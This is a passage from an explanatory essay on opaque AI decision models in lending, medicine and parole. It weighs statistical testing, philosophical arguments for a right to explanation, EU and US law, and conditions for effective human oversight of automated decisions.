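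*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Debevoise, makes a similar comparison for lending. A loan officer can name her main reasons for refusing someone, but she probably can't say exactly how much each one counted, or whether her view of the economy influenced her. Zerilli and colleagues would keep explanations, but they prefer the kind that people give one another, in terms of aims and beliefs, to descriptions of a program's architecture.

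The second premise is weaker. If the bank could use a points table that is nearly as accurate as its network, it matters little that loan officers are opaque too. There may also be good reasons for a double standard, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend one for two kinds of situation. Scale seems to be a good reason, because a loan officer's blind spot affects the people whose files she handles, while a fault in a bank's only credit model could affect all of its customers, with no colleague who might have decided differently.

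Buijsman replies that other people can judge a human explanation even when it is imperfect. If a loan officer says she refused a loan because of three overdrafts, her manager can check whether there were three and object that three is too few to matter. This is useful even if something else influenced her, because the manager can reverse the refusal if the stated reason doesn't justify it. Buijsman suspects that people explain important decisions to each other because doing so improves the decisions, since explaining takes effort and they probably wouldn't bother otherwise.

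### How much a clean test proves

If tests are to replace explanations, it matters how much they can establish. Suppose a model labels scans as clear or suspicious, and it makes no errors on *n* independent cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run like this is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A clean run is weak evidence against a low error rate and strong evidence against a high one. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

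(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Independent cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single error in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need about 47,000 cases to bring it back down to 1 in 10,000.

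Only cases in which the error could have occurred count towards *n*. Suppose one scan in 200 shows a cancer, and a hospital wants to show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 cancers. It needs 30,000 scans with cancer, so it has to collect about 6 million scans. Similarly, only cases from a particular group of patients count towards the bound for that group. If the model detected all 30,000 cancers but only 300 of them were in women under 30, the bound for those women is 1 in 100.

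One borrower's outcome can't prove a 15 percent estimate wrong, so the bank has to check whether groups of borrowers default as often as predicted. If 10,000 people each have a true risk of 8 percent, 19 times out of 20 between about 750 and 850 of them will default. With only 100 people, anything from 3 to 13 defaults would be unsurprising. These ranges assume that one person's default is unrelated to another's, which is false in a recession.

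Developers can also weaken a test by using it too often. Durán warns that they can artificially produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. A model that errs once in 200 cases has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 1,000 cases without an error. But if a developer tries 100 such models whose errors are unrelated, there is almost an even chance that at least one will. The 3/*n* bound would then put that model's error rate below 1 in 333, when it is actually 1 in 200. To avoid this, somebody other than the developer should hold back fresh cases and use them for only one test.

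### When new cases differ from the tested ones

Even a well-run test supports conclusions only about cases like those in it. Data shift occurs when the cases a model handles in use differ from those in its training or tests. Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of scans from a familiar machine and 20 percent of scans from a new one. If the new machine produced 2 percent of the test scans, the overall error rate in the test would be about 1.4 percent. If the hospital then replaced more of its machines and that share rose to 30 percent, the error rate would rise to 6.7 percent, even though the model had not changed.

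Sometimes the inputs look the same but their relation to the outcome changes. Overdrafts might predict risky borrowing well in an ordinary year but poorly after a jump in energy prices, when many careful people have them too. Software that compares new data with old can detect a new type of customer or scanner, but it may miss a change in what an overdraft means until the outcomes come in, which takes about six months for a model like Nubank's.

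A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data for a reason unrelated to the task, as the word "portable" did on chest X-rays. If the tested hospitals all use portable machines mainly for their sickest patients, a model that relies on the word will do well at all of them but fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Testing at more hospitals raises the chance of including one where the word doesn't correlate with illness. Testers can also erase the word and see whether the output changes, but only if they already suspect that the model relies on it.

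*The Allure of Simplicity*, by Grote, gives two reasons why opacity matters in medicine. It can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data used to build it, and harder for clinicians to work with the model. Durán's theory allows for the first problem, since he defines reliability by how an algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, not just by how it has performed so far. A test shows only how the algorithm performed on the cases tested. To extend that result to a new hospital, someone has to judge which differences between hospitals matter, which is difficult without knowing what the model relies on.

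### Storms, proofs and parole

This difficulty is less serious when people find out quickly and fully whether a model was right. Hurricane forecasting is close to ideal in this respect. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the meteorology writer Michael Lowry (September 2026), compares DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and their strength about as well.

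Forecasters know within days where the storm went, and the forecast has no effect on its path. They can therefore score every prediction, and they would soon notice if the model began to fail. But they can't count twenty forecasts of one hurricane as twenty independent cases, and a season may contain no storm of the most dangerous kind.

Mathematicians don't need an AI's track record to accept its proof, because they can check the proof itself. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai discusses the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026). The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, which tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. People still have to check that the formal statement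 matches the conjecture, but they don't have to understand or trust the model that wrote the proof.

Parole is at the other extreme. If a board keeps a prisoner in jail because a model rates him as likely to reoffend, nobody learns what he would have done outside. The board sees the model's mistakes only among the people it releases. An employer likewise learns how well its hires perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed. A manager who has seen the model's scores may also give better ratings and projects to the hires who scored highly. Buijsman notes that accuracy becomes hard to define in social settings like these, where a model's outputs change the situation it is supposed to predict.

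The bank has the same problem with the woman it refused, but it could test its model by lending to 500 randomly chosen applicants whose predicted risk is 15 percent. If the model is accurate, about 75 should default. If only 35 do, the bank has been turning away people whose risk is well within its limit. The bank would lose some money on bad loans, but a parole board can hardly release dangerous prisoners at random. Researchers can learn something by comparing strict boards with lenient ones, provided both see similar prisoners, but not about the prisoners whom every board would refuse.

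The case for relying on tests is strong for hurricane forecasts, and the question hardly comes up for proofs. The case is weakest when refusing someone prevents us from learning whether the refusal was right, which is also when the person refused has most reason to complain.

### A reliable model and an unreliable decision

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, as reliabilists hold, a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In high-stakes settings, a model usually advises a person, who may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. He cites experiments in which people with a more accurate model made decisions that were no better, or even worse.

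For a yes-or-no decision the relation is simple:

accuracy of the decisions = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Here *a* is the share of the model's outputs that are right, *f* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer follows, and *c* is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time, and the reviewer follows 95 percent of its right outputs and corrects 20 percent of its wrong ones. The final decisions are then right 87.5 percent of the time, which is worse than the model alone. She would have to correct 45 percent of the wrong outputs to match the model's accuracy. If the model were right 99 percent of the time and she still overrode 5 percent of its right outputs, she would lower accuracy even if she corrected every wrong one.

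A reliabilist can accept all this and say that hospitals and banks should test the whole arrangement, including the reviewer. London's proposed trials would do that, since they measure what happens to patients. Buijsman concedes that if people working with an opaque model get better results, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to prefer a less accurate process that can be explained. He doubts this will happen often when the reviewer only agrees or disagrees with the model, and would rather change the model's role.

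The arithmetic can even support keeping the model and removing the bank's reviewer, but only if the figure for *a* is trustworthy. The hurricane center has such a figure, but a parole board has one only for the prisoners it released, so it can't tell whether a reviewer who overrides the model is adding errors or removing them.

Buijsman's other objection is that mistakes are harder to correct when decisions can't be explained. Institutions improve partly because people challenge their decisions. An applicant who knows which data the bank used can point out a wrong entry, but she can't challenge the reasoning without knowing what it was. A model that starts out more accurate could therefore end up less accurate than a process that people can correct. A reliabilist would answer that developers can look for patterns in the errors, retrain the model and test it again. Buijsman grants that this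 sometimes works and that explanations wouldn't always make repairs easy, since developers have few ways to change a network other than retraining it. But retraining reduces errors across thousands of future applications without telling the woman with the £30,000 income whether the bank made an error in hers.

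## The case that people are owed reasons

Several philosophers think the bank would owe the woman a reason even if it made no error in her case. Their arguments don't depend on how often a model is wrong, so we can test them by imagining a model that is always right and asking what she has lost when it refuses her.

Even if a lender's model is "always right," an applicant can have grounds to dispute its decision. An estimate of 15 percent is right if 15 out of every 100 such borrowers default, which means that 85 would have repaid. Two models can both be right in this sense and still give the woman different estimates. Suppose 60 of those 100 people have permanent jobs and 3 of the 60 default, while 12 of the other 40 do. A model without job data correctly assigns all 100 a risk of 15 percent, while a model with job data correctly assigns 5 percent to the 60 and 30 percent to the rest. If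 the woman has a permanent job and the bank accepts a risk of 5 percent but not 15, she gets the loan only under the second model. She could complain that the bank ignored her job, but only if she knows that it did.

A model that knew exactly who would default is a harder test for the arguments, because nobody it refused would have repaid.

### Planning around an unknown rule

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without learning what he is supposed to have done. Her real-life example comes from Washington, D.C., which introduced a model in 2009 to identify poor teachers and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could not find anyone to explain their scores. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it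 could not explain.

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests to the people who make decisions about you and to pursue your goals under their rules. People need to know the rules in order to plan and to have a say in what the rules should be. They also need to know how an institution applied the rules in order to get mistakes corrected. She thinks this interest is strong enough to ground a right when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it, and when it can provide explanations without too great a burden.

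Vredenburgh also argues that evidence of unfair treatment is no substitute for an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs that required personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Someone who learns only that they failed a test, or that an employer looked at their credit score, is unlikely to know what the employer inferred from it or whether that inference was correct. So Vredenburgh wants institutions to state the rule they applied and the main reasons for it.

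If the model never makes a mistake, looking back becomes much less useful, but people still need to plan. Vaassen (2022) isolates this need in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* with an imaginary system, GOV-1, that uses a questionnaire to select people for all government jobs. No team of humans or rival program would choose better candidates. GOV-1 is unbiased, people trust it, anyone it rejects can have a different system reconsider the application, and the government answers for its mistakes. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to study for higher grades, go abroad for a year or keep her role in the student union.

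Vaassen concludes that even a reliable and fair system can undermine people's autonomy, by which he means their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. The refused borrower has lost something similar. Even if the bank was right to refuse her this year, she doesn't know whether to look for a better-paid job or to stop using her overdraft before she applies again.

She can find out without seeing inside the network. Vaassen considers a system transparent to her to the extent that she can understand what caused its outputs and how changing those causes would change the outputs. The bank can learn a lot about this by varying the inputs. Vaassen admits that such methods may mistake correlation for causation. Like Rudin, he also worries that the smallest change by the program's measure may not be the easiest one for her to make.

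An applicant can also change the model's output without changing her risk. Suppose overdrafts predict default only because people with unstable incomes tend to have them. If the bank tells the woman to avoid overdrafts, she could borrow from her sister instead and pass next year with the same unstable income. Once enough applicants do this, the model stops predicting default accurately. Vaassen gives a similar example in which students join a debate club only because GOV-1 rewards it. Vredenburgh would avoid the problem by explaining what generally causes people to repay loans, rather than which proxies the lender uses. That would be better advice, but the bank would have to discover those causes, because an accurate predictive model doesn't supply them.

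Both philosophers accept limits on what people are owed. Vaassen values transparency because it supports autonomy, so other goods can outweigh it, and he warns that publishing the criteria may mostly help people who can afford to meet them. Vredenburgh would let institutions keep a complex model and explain it through simpler rules that are only approximately true, with free experts to help people use them. Rudin's objection to simplified imitations applies here, because people can't plan around a simpler rule that gets their cases wrong. Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. Where a decision distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, she would rule out an opaque process that gives them no chance to understand how to meet its rules. She treats credit as an entitlement in discussing US law, so on her view the bank's network would be hard to defend unless people could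 act on its explanations.

### Choosing a treatment

The philosopher Berman Chan, quoted by Buijsman, makes the related argument that treating patients effectively and with respect "requires being able to explain medical diagnosis or treatment recommendation".

Suppose a model is always right about which treatment will keep a cancer patient alive longest. It recommends one that gives her four years with constant nausea over one that gives her three fairly comfortable years. The prediction is correct, but the recommendation suits her only if she values the extra year more than her comfort. If her doctor can't tell her that the model ranks treatments by length of life, she may give up the comfort she would have preferred without realising she had a choice.

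To make that choice, though, she needs to know what the model was designed to optimize and what to expect from each treatment, not how it calculated the four years. The argument is weaker for a diagnosis, because her preferences don't affect whether she has cancer. She might still find an unexplained diagnosis hard to accept, or give up on a painful treatment because nobody could tell her why she needed it. These are good reasons to want an explanation, but if the model were known to be infallible, its record might persuade her just as well.

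### Power that the public can check

Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision goes against. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He thinks serious power over others is acceptable only if it serves good ends, follows proper procedures and is held by people with a right to use it. When those people govern, meaning that they set and enforce an institution's rules, ordinary competent citizens must be able to find out whether they follow proper procedures and have a right to use their power.

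Lazar illustrates the need for openness with a town that appoints 100 residents as litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and says he is a constable. This is true, but he can't prove it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger any authority over you.

This argument applies even if the model is always right. Lazar compares preferring accuracy to accepting a wise and kind dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. He also says that when a decision is justified, the person it affects will often have no valid complaint of her own, while the rest of the community still does. So on his account the woman may have lost nothing as an applicant, but she and everyone else have lost the ability to check how lenders use their power.

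It is less clear that a bank governs anyone. Lazar includes credit decisions among the uses of AI that give some people power over others, but his main examples of governing are public agencies and social media companies. A bank that refuses a loan is a weak example of governing if the applicant can try ten others. The argument is much stronger if all eleven banks use the same score, because the company that calculates it then sets the terms of borrowing for the whole market.

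Lazar is more tolerant of opacity in medicine, where researchers can run trials and doctors usually want what their patients want, than in lending, where the lender's interests can conflict with the borrower's. He wants to know which rules the institution applied, what data it used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people made the choices that led to it. He doesn't ask even lenders for a technical account of the network. An institution can often provide the information he wants for the system as a whole, without explaining every decision.

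### Is it enough to publish how the system works?

If the public mainly needs to check the system, the bank might meet that need by publishing information about it. Buijsman describes two such proposals, one by Loi and colleagues from 2021 and his own from 2024. The institution would state its goals, how it translated them into a technical specification, and how well the system meets them. It would also publish the quantity that training minimises, the error rates, any known biases, and how well its human checks and appeals work. It could do all this without explaining the network's inner workings.

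Australia's Robodebt scandal shows how useful such information can be. The government used an automated system to find people who had received too much in benefits. The system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. The system would divide his A$26,000 by 26, record earnings of A$1,000 for each fortnight when he was out of work, and issue a demand for repayment. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigns had publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own notices. Lazar adds that the explanation revealed a rule that the government should not have applied.

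But the Robodebt calculation can be stated in one sentence, and anyone who knew it could redo it for their own case. Even if the bank published that its network predicts whether a customer will be 65 days late with a payment, and that it ranks borrowers well, the woman would still not know what counted against her. Buijsman now makes this objection to both proposals, including his own. He argues that they allow people to challenge the use of a system, but that a system can be acceptable overall and still get one decision wrong, and the published information gives her little help in contesting that decision.

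The information she needs depends on what she wants to contest. If the bank shows her the data it used, she can point out that one of the three overdrafts belongs to another customer. If it lists the kinds of data it uses, she can point out that they leave out her permanent job. Neither disclosure helps if the facts are correct and complete but the bank draws the wrong conclusion from them, for example by treating a two-day overdraft after a late salary payment as a sign of financial trouble.

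Buijsman considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer that would let people challenge the reasoning indirectly. The applicant suggests a different rule for approving or refusing applications. Their framework compares it with the rule the lender's system uses, to try to show that a different decision would be better overall. The woman could suggest ignoring overdrafts that last less than three days. But nobody knows what rule the bank's network uses, and it may already ignore them. Even if a retrained network would lend to her, she would have to show why the bank should prefer it, which is hard without knowing what the old one got wrong.

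Some legal philosophers would keep the right to make such challenges even if the model were always right and every challenge failed. Buijsman quotes Meyerson and Mackenzie, who say that defendants should be able to present evidence "even if this is not necessary to reach the right result". This is plausible for a criminal trial, where a court that refused to listen would be treating the defendant with contempt. For a loan, the better argument for contestability is that in practice nobody can know that the model is always right, and applicants' challenges are one way a bank discovers the model's errors.

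Some philosophers reject a general right to reasons. According to MINT's summary of *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg accept that explanations sometimes matter, but argue that a right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The borrower's case partly supports them. If she wants to correct her data, she needs access to it, and if she wants credit, a second lender may help her more than a letter giving reasons. But neither data access nor a second lender would tell her how to qualify next year. The case for giving reasons is therefore strongest when the decision matters a great deal, the person will face it again, and they can do something about the result.

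### A reason or only a name?

The bank could have a loan officer sign the refusal. This would partly meet Lazar's demands, since the public could find out who made the decision and who authorized her to make it. Whether the applicant also gets a reason depends on what the officer did before she signed.

Suppose a loan officer sees that the model puts an applicant's risk at 15 percent, looks through the file, notices three overdrafts and writes that she refused the loan because of them. The bank could check this by looking at her decisions on other applicants with three overdrafts and a similar income. If she approves those loans when the model puts the risk at 5 percent, she refused this one because of the model's estimate and used the overdrafts to justify it afterwards. If she refuses them whatever the model's estimate, the overdrafts are her reason, and the applicant can argue with it.

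Even in the first case, the stated reason has some value because a manager can reject it as inadequate, as Buijsman's defence of human explanations suggests. But suppose the applicant shows that all three overdrafts were the bank's fault. An officer who relied on the overdrafts would have to reconsider, while one who relied on the 15 percent still has that figure and can look for another reason in the file. The applicant can then complain to a named person, but that person doesn't know why the model rated her as risky either.

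### What the law grants a refused borrower

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes it as legally controversial whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The CJEU largely settled the point in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case of the customer who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

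This addresses Vaassen's worry that a company could truthfully explain a refusal by listing which nodes of its network had switched on. It also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that objects to disclosure has to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. A country can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

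The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions based solely on automated processing. Vaassen warned in 2022 that even slight human involvement might free a company from the duty to provide it. An applicant could then lose her right to an explanation because a loan officer signed the decision, even if the officer gave her no reason. The CJEU narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. A bank that wants to avoid the duty would have to show that its officers decide for themselves.

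Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output, as well as fully automated ones. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including checks on individuals' creditworthiness. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. It partly addresses Vaassen's criticism that the draft Act required transparency towards the organisations using AI but not towards the people affected.

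The Act as passed in 2024 made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as credit until December 2027. The European Commission drafted the delay to cover the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. An applicant could therefore argue that she has had her Article 86 right since August, and a bank could reply that its system doesn't count as high-risk until the definition applies.

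US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. But under the official commentary to the regulation, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. Vredenburgh contrasts this duty with US discrimination law, under which employers have to justify a hiring practice only once there is evidence of discrimination. She suggests that lenders owe more because a single credit decision matters more than a single job application.

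In a 2022 circular on complex models, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that they must be able to validate any post-hoc method they use to find those reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general move away from regulating by guidance. The duty to give specific reasons remains in force whatever weight the circular still carries, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

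Suppose each of these rules applied to the woman with the £30,000 income.

| Rule | What the bank might write | Can the opaque model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | "We used your income and account history. Without the three overdrafts, we would have estimated your risk at 8 percent and lent to you." | Yes, by rerunning the model with different data |
| Article 86 | "Our model estimated your risk at 15 percent. We lend only below 10 percent. An officer reviewed your file and agreed." | Probably, depending on what counts as a "main element" |
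| Regulation B | "Recent overdrafts. Insufficient income." | On paper, but the reasons may be inaccurate |

The US letter is the hardest for the bank to get right, although it looks the simplest. The commentary allows lenders to pick the factors on which an applicant falls furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. That works well for a points table, where each fact has its own score. For a network, the bank has to construct the scores with a method such as SHAP, and the choice of comparison affects the reasons. Compared with the average applicant, overdrafts added 5.5 points to the woman's risk and income added 3.5, so the bank would probably list both. Suppose that people who just pass have a risk of 9.5 percent, with 3 points from income and 0.5 from overdrafts. She is 5 points worse than them on overdrafts but only half a point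 worse on income, so the bank might leave income out. She wouldn't learn that a better-paid job could also have got her the loan.

An opaque model can therefore comply with all three rules on paper. The GDPR letter is the most useful for planning, because it identifies something the woman could change. None of the three letters contains what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which here would be a justification for holding three overdrafts against someone with her income. If she replies that her employer paid her late three times, the bank can correct any wrong data and rerun the model. But if the data are correct, the output will be the same, and nobody at the bank can tell her whether the model treated the overdrafts as a sign of something that isn't true of her.

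## The case for a trained human overseer

People who defend human oversight think a competent reviewer can make up for the missing explanation. A loan officer can't see why the bank's network put an applicant's risk at 15 percent, but she can phone the applicant and ask about past overdrafts. She knows the case, can find out things the model didn't have, can stop a bad decision, and answers for the result. On this view, the bank may use a network it can't explain as long as someone like her makes the final decision.

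### What an officer can add to a score

Take the earlier example of a model without job data, in which 3 of the 60 borrowers with permanent jobs default and 12 of the other 40 do. An officer who sees the woman's permanent contract can update the estimate with Bayes' rule. She multiplies the odds of default by the share of defaulters who have permanent jobs, divided by the share among people who repay:

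new odds = 15/85 × (3/15) ÷ (57/85) = 3/57

Three defaults for every 57 repayments is a risk of 5 percent, so the bank should lend. The officer can work this out without knowing how the network arrived at 15 percent.

The officer does need to know that the 15 percent doesn't already reflect the job. A network that processes bank transactions may detect a regular salary, even if no column in its data is headed "permanent job". If it did so here, the woman's risk is still 15 percent after the officer has seen the contract, and by counting the job twice the officer would make a loan that breaks the bank's limit. A signed contract for a better job that starts next month is safer evidence, because it hasn't yet affected the transactions in the woman's account.

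The officer can correct an opaque model most reliably when she has a fact that the model couldn't have used. With any other fact, she has to guess how much the score already reflects it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an overseer needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system. They give four conditions and count oversight as effective only if the person meets all of them:

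- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other people involved.

Each condition can fail separately. The cases below come from *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions.

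| Condition | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override a program that sorted job seekers into three groups, but some managers discouraged or banned overrides. |
| Epistemic access | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for violence between partners. |
| Self-control | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018. |
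| Fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for the number of debt notices, and many sent them out without a proper review. |

Opacity mainly reduces an overseer's epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder overseers, and they link the system's understandability to epistemic access alone. Understandability is one of eleven factors that improve that access. Others include the overseer's expertise in the subject, her training, a clear presentation of the model's inputs and outputs, and the chance to think about a case before seeing the model's answer. They also say that she needs only enough knowledge to do her job, not perfect knowledge.

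This gives defenders of oversight their best reply to opacity. If an officer can get enough knowledge from other sources, she can do without an explanation. But a list of helpful factors doesn't show that more of one makes up for the lack of another. A doctor's expertise may help her reject an absurd diagnosis but not a plausible one that is wrong. Sterz and colleagues say it will take considerable research to establish how some of these factors affect overseers.

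Opacity can also weaken an officer's intention to correct bad outputs. Many organisations ask staff to justify an override. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to file a report may let a bad output stand because she doubts she could explain her objection well. The network's 15 percent comes without reasons, so the loan officer has nothing specific to rebut. She has to justify trusting her own impression of the applicant over a number from a model that did well in tests.

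In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 30 AI experts whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. According to *AI Explainability*, the panel article republished by Data Privacy Brasil, 77 percent disagreed. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said that without insight into how a system reaches its conclusions, the human becomes a rubber stamp. Linda Leopold of H&M Group said that effective oversight relies on explainability.

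Some panelists doubted that explanations would always be available. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become so complex. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thought oversight doesn't remove the need for explanations, but that strong oversight and subject expertise are critical when an explanation isn't possible. Her position is close to the case for a trained overseer, although she treats the overseer as a fallback.

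The vote shows what these experts believe, and the panel didn't measure how reviewers perform. Several of them also wanted explanations for other reasons, such as due process and public trust, which would still apply even if the loan officer caught every error.

### What the overseer would have to learn

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that an overseer can be an expert in the subject or a specialist in detecting AI failures. The two would need different training.

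A loan officer who has assessed applications by herself knows that a late salary can cause an overdraft, and knows which documents would show that it did. This knowledge is useful with any model because it concerns the borrower. But according to the panel article's advice to companies, overseers need to understand an AI system's limitations, biases and typical failures as well as the subject itself.

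The EDPS recommends showing trainees a sample of cases the system got wrong and teaching them how to respond. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Knowing a model's weaknesses also helps people decide where to look. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as using what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points. The workshops studied how people experienced the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

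Training of this kind can cover only the failures that someone has already found, and the worry about opaque models is that they have undiscovered ones. If the bank understands a failure well enough to teach it, it can often correct the failure directly. Suppose the bank discovers that its network predicts a 15 percent risk of default for people whose salaries arrive late, when only 6 percent of them default. It could adjust their scores automatically, which would be more dependable than asking every officer to remember the problem. Teaching officers about a failure makes more sense when only a person can recognise the cases it affects, such as overdrafts that began when a couple separated.

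Overseers need general habits of checking to catch failures that nobody has found yet. People who see a model's answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. The EDPS therefore suggests asking overseers to record their own decision before they see the system's, if there is time. Suppose an officer disagrees with the network on 50 applications and then switches to its answer on 48 of them without looking anything up. Her manager would have good reason to suspect automation bias, although the network might have been right about most of the 48.

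Overseers also need to know which mistakes matter most. The EDPS compares a bank that wrongly flags a payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a hospital that misses a case of breast cancer. A loan officer needs to know how the bank weighs a wrong refusal against a bad loan. Otherwise her overrides may make the network's decisions worse by the bank's own standard.

Sterz and colleagues think training can help with all four of their conditions. For example, it can teach people to notice when their attention is slipping. But training can't give them time or authority, which have to come from their employer.

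### How European law relies on the overseer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. When a bank relies on a contract or on consent to automate a loan decision, the applicant can still demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

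Article 22 therefore treats a human as the main protection against a bad automated decision. But like the GDPR's right to information, it covers only "solely" automated decisions, so companies have an incentive to involve a person in name only.

The CJEU dealt with a version of this problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. If the court had agreed, the rules on solely automated decisions might have applied to neither company, because SCHUFA hadn't made a decision and the lender's decision wasn't solely automated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU therefore treated the score as the automated decision.

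The woman's bank calculates its own score, so in her case the question is whether the bank's decision is solely automated. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that a loan officer's signature wouldn't be enough to show that it isn't, if the officer almost always follows the score. The ruling sets no threshold for how often is too often, and one would be hard to choose, because an officer who agrees with the network on 998 files out of 1,000 may not be reading them, or may be reading them carefully and finding that the network is nearly always right.

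The EU's AI Act says more about what the overseer must be able to do. Under Article 14, as the European Commission publishes it, the company that develops a high-risk system has to provide it in a form that lets overseers:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
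- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Neither article requires the overseer to be able to explain why the system produced a particular output. Sterz and colleagues read the first requirement as covering the system's limitations but not necessarily all its details. A bank could therefore keep its opaque network if its officers understand what the network can and can't do. The Act largely adopts the view that a trained person can compensate for opacity, though Article 86 also gives people the right to an explanation.

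Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in these articles. The fourth, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent because the law regulates what people do more than what they want. They also find it odd that the Act mentions automation bias but not other biases or problems such as exhaustion.

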